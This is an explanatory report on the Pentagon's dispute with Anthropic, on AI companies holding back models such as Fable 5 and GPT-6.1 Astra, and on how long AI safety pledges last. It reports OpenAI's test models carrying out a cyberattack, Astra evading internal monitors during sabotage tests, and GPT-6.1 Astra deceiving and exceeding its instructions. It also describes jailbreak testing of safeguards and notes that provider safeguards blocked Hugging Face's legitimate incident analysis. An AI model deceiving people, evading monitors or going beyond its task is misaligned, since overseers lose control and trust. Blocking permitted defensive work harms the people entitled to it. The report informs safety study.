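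Some agencies blocked Claude that day, and it was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. Michael wrote a four-page justification after the announcement, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said the two sides were "very close". On Thursday the department's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

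### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's designation rested on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Lin issued an injunction 17 days later that blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under one of the laws. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court left the designation under the other law in force.

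| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 law on risks to military information systems | 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: blocked | 8 April: left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

The Pentagon objected in principle to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could support. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions, which in his view belonged to the president and the American people. A practical argument for the Pentagon's position is that contract terms can be unclear in borderline cases, and soldiers may have to act before a lawyer can interpret them.

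Michael's memo went much further. It called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence for this was poor. Once a model is on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The government first warned of such interference, then warned instead that the company might tamper with a future version. But the department and outside cloud providers test each new model before it goes into use. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

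Officials complained that Anthropic had used the press against the Pentagon, and Judge Lin concluded that they had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also found that they had not given the company a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott it. The 2010 law concerns the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and before March the Pentagon's files contained no suggestion that Anthropic might be an adversary.

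The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years, but the punishment came only after he rejected the contract term. This is a fair point, but the refusal and the public row happened at almost the same time, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more. Judge Lin also had remarks in which officials repeatedly mentioned the company's rhetoric and statements to the press. She noted that other parts of the government were still eager to work with Anthropic. By April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using the company's new Mythos model.

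The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon much more freedom. In April they refused to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases "during an active military conflict". That conflict, the war with Iran, gave the court a reason to let the designation stand while the case went on. The war had not caused the dispute, since the Pentagon had made its demand the previous autumn.

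In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. Much of the disagreement with Judge Lin is over whether a supplier must be hostile before officials can call it a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. CCIA, a technology trade group, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

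Both rulings can stand because the cases concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while the wider ban and the boycott remain unlawful. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the full court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

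### Claude in wartime, and the other suppliers

The Pentagon kept using Claude after it called Anthropic a threat. Hegseth's order required the company to keep supplying the department for up to six months, so the Pentagon was allowed to use Claude during the Iran war. Claude had already been part of "various military operations" since 2024, according to the April court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

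Claude's role in the war itself is less certain. The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" against Iran and that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but this does not establish that Claude was one of those tools. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department cancelled Anthropic's contracts in March, but government lawyers later told Judge Lin that the company's federal contracts had not been terminated yet. The lawyers are probably more reliable, since they represented the side that would have cancelled the contracts. Either way, Anthropic's two prohibitions do not seem to have stopped the military from using Claude for other purposes during a war.

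OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater", although he was describing a competitor that had just gained from his company's exclusion. The court record does not include the deal's terms. Any new AI contract the department signed after 9 January should have included Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, but it could also have included technical safeguards or promises about particular uses. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI, Google or xAI conceded.

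Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Their support may have helped Anthropic's legal arguments, but it did not reduce the Pentagon's choice of suppliers.

### What the refusal cost and what it protected

Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It put the possible loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

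Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Judge Lin replied that her injunction had prevented much of the harm. We therefore can't observe how much harm the refusal would have caused without it. The September ruling could still add to the harm. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor might do so even for unrelated work, because keeping two sets of software is expensive and it could lose a government contract over a mistake.

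The company has faced these consequences for a refusal that limits only its own product. If another supplier offers a comparable model for all lawful uses, the military can still get the capability, delayed only by the time it takes to switch software. Hegseth had made this point when he told Amodei about the other vendors. The refusal would slow the Pentagon considerably only if Claude were much better than its rivals at something the military needed, or if enough rivals also refused. By then, some rivals had withdrawn earlier pledges against weapons work.

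The prohibitions still had some value. Without them, anyone who wanted to build Claude into an autonomous weapon would have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, but the department can rewrite the directive, and the Deputy Secretary can waive its senior approvals. No official could waive the limits in Anthropic's contract, though they were hard to enforce because the company had no way of knowing whether the military kept to them. The Pentagon could object to the limits without having a forbidden use in mind. Judge Lin's account mentions no planned autonomous weapon or surveillance programme for which the department wanted Claude, and the two sides argued mainly about who should decide how it could be used.

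The case is also hard to treat as a test of how limits survive a sudden crisis. The demand came during ordinary contract negotiations, and Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions before the ultimatum. By late November, the remaining two had lasted about nine months past the ultimatum, with no sign that the company had given them up, so how long they will ultimately last is unknown. Conditions also favoured the limits, because the company had other customers and a judge intervened within a month. A firm that depended on military sales might have held out for much less time.

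In June the White House extended its position to all suppliers. NSPM-11 bars companies from withdrawing deployed models on their own and tells agencies to make sure that no supplier can materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy, including subcontracts. It is debatable whether a restriction like Anthropic's would count, because the company's terms gave it no technical power to withdraw or alter a deployed model, and a single refusal is not obviously a repeated pattern. But another AI company's lawyers would have to consider the risk before proposing similar terms.

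The memorandum also allows waivers. If national security requires it, the head of an agency can keep working for up to a year with a company that would otherwise lose its contracts over restrictions the government rejects. The White House lists operational needs, testing and sharing intelligence about threats among the possible reasons. Two of the president's senior advisers must receive a written report within 30 days.

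## How long do AI companies keep a finished capability back?

In the few cases with clear dates, AI companies have kept finished models from the public for between two months and almost two years. Google's delay was the longest, and it ended partly because of sudden competition from OpenAI. Google announced a chatbot 68 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The other releases followed no obvious emergency. Companies spent most of the time before releasing their models deciding whether to release them and, in recent cases, building safeguards.

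| Model | Company announces it but holds it back | Public gets it | Days | Shock before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | None |
| Google's LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | 21 March 2023, as Bard | 672 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 |
| Claude Mythos class | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | No release by early December | Censored | An attack by the company's own models in July |

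These counts start when the public officially learned of each model, so they understate how long the companies held the models back. For example, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The public heard of one OpenAI research prototype only because it took part in a cyberattack in July 2026.

### GPT-2 and Google's chatbot

GPT-2 was a program that could continue almost any passage of text, sometimes well enough to pass for human writing. OpenAI at first published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published a larger version in May 2019, another in August and the full model in November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

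By then, the limit was much less effective. In August, 75 days before OpenAI released the original, two graduate students from Brown University had trained and published their own model of the same size, which anyone could use to write spam.

Google had a capable chatbot long before ChatGPT. It presented LaMDA, a model for conversation, in May 2021, and from August 2022 it let a small number of people try restricted versions in an app. Its managers worried that a chatbot would make false or offensive statements and damage Google's reputation as a reliable source of facts. Google probably also waited because a chatbot might have taken revenue from search advertising.

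OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and gave selected testers access that day. Google opened a public waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. On 10 May, 161 days after ChatGPT's launch, it dropped the list and extended Bard to about 180 countries.

Google's original worry proved reasonable. Its first advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT's success gave Google much more to lose by waiting, though it did not make LaMDA more accurate. This is the clearest case of an AI company releasing a held-back capability because a rival launched first, though Google presumably spent part of the 111 days testing and improving the product.

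### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

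Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to eventually offer everyone models of the same class, but only after developing safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It did not set a date or name a test that the safeguards had to pass.

A week later, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, and also limited it to selected organisations, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026). Anthropic therefore had no publicly available competing model of the same kind to catch up with. But organisations without access spent two months lobbying for it, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports.

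In late May Anthropic wrote that it planned to release Mythos-class models to all customers soon, but that they needed stronger cyber safeguards first (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2026). On 2 June it admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of around 200. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

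Seven days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and said its new safeguards were robust enough for this.

### How Fable 5 withholds what Mythos can do

Fable 5 differs from the restricted Claude Mythos 5 mainly in the classifiers that screen its users' requests. They detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier detects one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

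The company also published the results of several tests of the safeguards. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. One of Anthropic's partners tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. In another test, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but the testers did not try to evade them, so the result is only weak evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect attackers before they do much harm.

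### Did Anthropic abandon the limit or narrow it?

Anthropic mostly narrowed the restriction. In April it had withheld the whole model because of one dangerous skill, hacking, so accountants and ordinary programmers could not use it either. With Fable 5, Anthropic gave them the model but still withheld help with hacking. The switch-on time for office work and ordinary programming was 63 days. The general public still could not use the model's full hacking skills in October, when Anthropic last reworked its access rules. A table with one row per model does not show this difference.

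It is harder to tell whether the safeguards met the April condition, because Anthropic both set the condition and decided when it was met. The decision looks abrupt because, according to the statement of 2 June, no company had yet developed such safeguards, and a week later they were ready for worldwide use.

Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic gave up precision to save time. On 2 June it had said that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. The safeguards it launched were deliberately imprecise, and blocked many harmless requests to catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the month before launch, Anthropic had also moved staff from other teams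 to double the number of people working on the problem. This doesn't fully explain the change, because the June statement had called for safeguards that were "highly robust" as well as precise.

Anthropic also had a financial reason to hurry. Just over a week before the launch, it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Both explanations could be true. The April condition included no measurable standard, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic relaxed the condition.

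Anthropic kept adjusting the limit after the launch and an 18-day interruption caused by the US export controls. On 7 August it updated the biology classifier, which then passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Students and patients benefited most. Fable 5 still could not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it was still of little use to professional biologists.

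Security professionals waited longer than the public for a version that suited their work. Trusted access gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, but at the June launch Penn had no clear timeline for a wider programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available inside a tool that scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot instruct the model directly, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the original restriction gave defenders a "window of time" to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. On 6 October, 182 days after the first announcement, the company opened an expanded programme in which security teams can apply for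 three levels of access.

The exceptions reportedly included offensive as well as defensive uses. By early June, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to help the agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to a Financial Times report cited by Axios. If the report is right, the US government could use the model for attacks while Anthropic still considered it too dangerous for the public.

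### Hugging Face's defenders

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, needed help from AI during an attack in July 2026, but the safeguards on commercial models hindered it. On Thursday 16 July, the company disclosed that it had detected an intrusion by AI agents earlier that week. Its staff had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and wanted to use AI to work out what had happened.

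When responding to a security incident, Hugging Face first tried leading models that companies offer over the internet. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not name the providers. The work required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

The team then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, released in mid-June by the Beijing company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which kept the stolen passwords in the attack record from leaving the company. Using the model, staff finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Hugging Face doesn't give an exact date for the switch, but it must have happened between the detection and the disclosure, so within a few days at most.

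By 21 July OpenAI had found that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing them. That day it announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme (OpenAI, 2026). The exception was useful for strengthening Hugging Face's defences afterwards, but it came at least five days after the team had found another model for the urgent work.

Before the attack, OpenAI's programme had already given vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 that could study malicious software. Vetting solves the problem Hugging Face had, because the provider checks the person in advance and doesn't have to guess the purpose of each request. But that person has to apply before the emergency. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers, which avoids the need to apply.

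### Limits and substitutes

As the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, a limit delays a user only until the first adequate substitute is available. If supplier *i* would take *Tᵢ* days to provide a capability, a user who can switch between suppliers waits

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + time to switch

If one adequate open-weight model exists, the first term is zero, however strict the other suppliers are. Hugging Face only had to install GLM 5.2. The same thing happened more slowly with GPT-2, when the students published their copy.

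David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded from the Hugging Face case that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, similarly argued in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that attackers respect no guardrails and defenders need the same capabilities. His business depends on open models, so he benefits if people accept this argument. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, where it said that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

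The argument depends heavily on the word "adequate". GLM 5.2 was good enough to read an attack record. Business Insider, as cited by Forlini, reported that it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answered Fable 5's blocked requests at launch. An attacker who downloaded GLM 5.2 would therefore have gained roughly the skill that Anthropic already considered safe enough for the public, but without safeguards. The additional skill of a Mythos-class model was still unavailable, and Anthropic forecast that it would remain scarce for another 6 to 12 months. That is long enough for defenders to repair many flaws.

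Screening can also slow attackers who could find a substitute. Some lack the hardware or knowledge to run a large model themselves. Those who use a hosted model must keep trying new ways around the safeguards, and each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice them. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test that led to the July attack. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company said retrospective testing suggested those safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is some evidence that screening works, although OpenAI was judging its own product after an embarrassing failure.

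However, screening affects the best-equipped attackers least, and it also hinders defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra, its next major model, would stop some legitimate security work. The case for screening is therefore strongest while the restricted model is clearly better than any model people can download. It weakens as open-weight models catch up, even if the safeguards remain just as effective.

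### OpenAI's tighter controls after the attack

Hugging Face wanted fewer limits on the models it used for defence, while OpenAI responded to the same attack by limiting its own research. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, and staff then decided project by project what could resume. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the attack, and barred its researchers from using it.

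OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models that the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring systems examined what models did with their tools, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models themselves. Staff were supposed to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

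OpenAI was also cautious because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and said the model needed stronger safeguards before release.

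The release came two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". Like Anthropic, OpenAI separated the dangerous skill from the rest of the model, reserving the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. The 27 days are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 63, because OpenAI was still testing the model when it gave the warning.

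OpenAI launched Astra despite some known weaknesses. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company reported that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI considered the improvement in behaviour more important.

OpenAI was less willing to compromise over the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for further directions, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet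 the Bar'*.

These faults were closely related to the model's autonomy, which should have made it attractive. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to handle tasks without human help. A model that works alone for longer does more damage if it misunderstands or ignores the limits of its task.

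The July attack probably made OpenAI stricter, since a model that exceeded its instructions had become a much more familiar danger, but the company might have rejected such a model anyway. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding the model back, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models the week before, so its customers already had something new to use.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a doubtful example of a held-back capability. OpenAI could have released it without further work, but a model that deceives its users is defective, like a drug with dangerous side effects, and more training might fix it. OpenAI launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers who had expected an upgrade in October waited only a few more weeks.

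## How long do written AI pledges last?

Four well-known AI pledges lasted between about ten months and almost seven years before the companies dropped or loosened them. No war, epidemic or cyberattack forced any of the changes. A pledge is riskier than a decision about a single release because it covers future models and customers, so the company cannot know what it will have to give up to keep it.

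| Pledge | Made | Changed | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" uses | By March 2023 | 10 January 2024 | At least nine months |
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks accepted norms | 7 June 2018 | 4 February 2025 | 2,434 days |
| OpenAI: safeguards that do not depend on what rivals do | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 | 484 days |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026 | 889 days |

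These four pledges cannot show how long a typical pledge lasts, because they attracted attention when the companies changed them, and pledges that companies keep are rarely news. Anthropic's restrictions on military use, for example, were still in place in late November 2026.

### Military work and weapons

OpenAI's usage policy used to forbid activities with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) reported that the company quietly deleted "military and warfare" on 10 January 2024. OpenAI still told customers not to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer explicitly banned other military work.

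OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it changed the policy "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether this was allowed. OpenAI therefore seems to have begun the work before it changed the rule.

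TechPlugged's *OpenAI Removes Explicit Prohibition on Military and Warfare Applications* quotes one critic of the timing, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. She called it "a notable moment" for OpenAI to remove its explicit ban on military and warfare uses, given the use of AI to choose targets in Gaza.

Google made its pledge after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. It let the contract lapse, and in June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue. The list, as quoted by DatacenterDynamics, included weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people or to help someone else do so, and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

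Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape (Fortune, 2025). When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises (AFP, in Fortune, 2025).

In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC accuses Google of breaking its promise. Senator Markey's office complains in a letter that the new principles use "vague language".

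The Chinese company DeepSeek had launched a cheap and capable model two weeks earlier, which was the nearest thing to a shock. President Trump had also just taken office. Either event might explain why Google acted that week, but Google cited a rivalry that had been growing for years.

Google's promise may have lasted so long because it was easy to keep. The words "principal purpose" allowed Google to sell ordinary computing services to the military, so for most of those years it could seek Pentagon contracts without breaking the promise.

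### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge could have cost the company far more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy therefore committed Anthropic to stopping its main business in some circumstances, even if its competitors carried on.

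The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic said the AI industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It also argued, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

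Version 3.0 took effect on the same day that Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum about military use. The two events were probably unrelated, since rewriting a long policy takes more than a day and the ultimatum concerned different promises.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to update it regularly, so a defender could argue that nobody should have read it as permanent. That argument is reasonable for small revisions but less convincing for the pause, which many readers took to be the main point of the policy.

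Anthropic was at least open about the change. It announced version 3.0 in a blog post (Anthropic, 2026) and keeps a dated list of every version. OpenAI, by contrast, did not point out what it had deleted in 2024, and a journalist noticed it. Anthropic's list includes three more revisions in the 91 days after version 3.0, which shows how easily the company can amend its policy.

### Why a good promise can become a bad bargain

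Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when somebody makes it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. An invented example shows how this can happen to an honest company:

1. A company considers promising to pause if its safeguards fall behind. The promise would win the trust of customers, recruits and regulators, a benefit *B* worth 10 units.
2. The company thinks there is a 10% chance, *p*, that it will ever have to pause, and that a pause would cost *C* = 50. The expected cost is 5, which is less than 10, so it makes the promise.
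3. Two years later its safeguards fall behind. The pause now costs the full 50, and the company has already enjoyed most of the benefit.
4. Breaking the promise would do damage worth *L* = 20, mostly to its reputation. Since 20 is less than 50, the company breaks it.

The company makes the promise if *B* > *pC*, but keeps it only if *L* > *C*. The chance *p* appears only in the first condition, so a low *p* can lead a company to make a promise that it would not keep.

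Outsiders can do the same arithmetic. If they expect the company to break its promise, they will trust it less from the start, and *B* shrinks. The company could therefore gain from a penalty that raised *L* above 50. The promise would still be worth making, because the benefit of 10 exceeds the expected cost of 5, and people would have a reason to believe it.

In 2026, an Anthropic board member wrote that the company's new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reports. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Flexibility is useful when circumstances change, but Ulysses's plan worked because he couldn't free himself.

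Anthropic's decision only partly fits this account. Growing competition raised *C*, as the account predicts. But the company also cited the lack of consensus on risks and argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If that argument is right, a company that cares about safety loses less by abandoning the promise, so *L* falls.

How much blame Anthropic deserves depends on what it could have foreseen. AI companies were already competing hard in September 2023, and Anthropic might have expected to have to pause alone one day. It could have written that condition into the promise from the start.

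### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires. The first version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a second version with a new condition, writing that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

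OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, and names Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded. But a condition like this can make a promise more believable. Few outsiders would expect OpenAI to keep an unconditional pledge if that meant losing its business to a less careful company. With the clause, OpenAI promises only to hold back while its rivals do. It gives up less by keeping that promise, so *L* is more likely to exceed *C*. Rivals also have a reason to keep their own safeguards, because they know OpenAI may respond if they drop them.

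The same clause makes the pledge easier to leave, because OpenAI could do so under the pledge's own terms, without publicly breaking a promise as it would have to if the pledge were unconditional. Launches by rival AI companies are fairly common, and OpenAI itself would decide whether a launch was risky enough and whether the other conditions were met.

If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless company could loosen the limits on all the others. Each of the others would still have to be somewhat safer than that company, but that may be a low standard. Anthropic had feared that the weakest developers would set the pace if it paused alone, and matching clauses could have the same result.

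The duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is the most useful of the four conditions because outsiders can check it. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment. Anthropic also seems to have made some of its promises depend on what other companies do, since its third policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### How far companies kept their promises to governments

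In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the commitments were explicitly aimed at frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. More companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen signatories on the commitments, using only the companies' public disclosures.

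OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A company can score low without having broken its promise. One with excellent security might avoid describing it, since a description could help thieves, and would then receive no credit. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promises. That is a serious weakness, because a company has little to lose by breaking its word if nobody can tell whether it has kept it.

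The scores are also weak evidence of whether a company will keep a promise that gets in the way of its business. The White House commitments mostly covered actions, such as testing models and publishing reports, that are fairly compatible with selling AI. OpenAI scored highest although it had dropped its military ban in 2024 and loosened its safeguards policy in 2025.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closer to a real limit. Companies including Anthropic promised to publish safety frameworks, which eight of the twenty had failed to do, and to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Whether Anthropic's 2026 policy is compatible with that promise is debatable, because the commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and gave nobody the authority to judge compliance.

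Even so, several people told Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that voluntary promises were a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than a legislature could pass a law and lawmakers could see how they worked in practice. Some of this has since happened. GovAI describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

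### What the law can compel

The three laws differ mainly in whether an authority can stop a model or only punish a company for not following or disclosing its own plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the duties under the two state laws, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) describes the European powers.

| Law | What large developers must do | What authorities can do |
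|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
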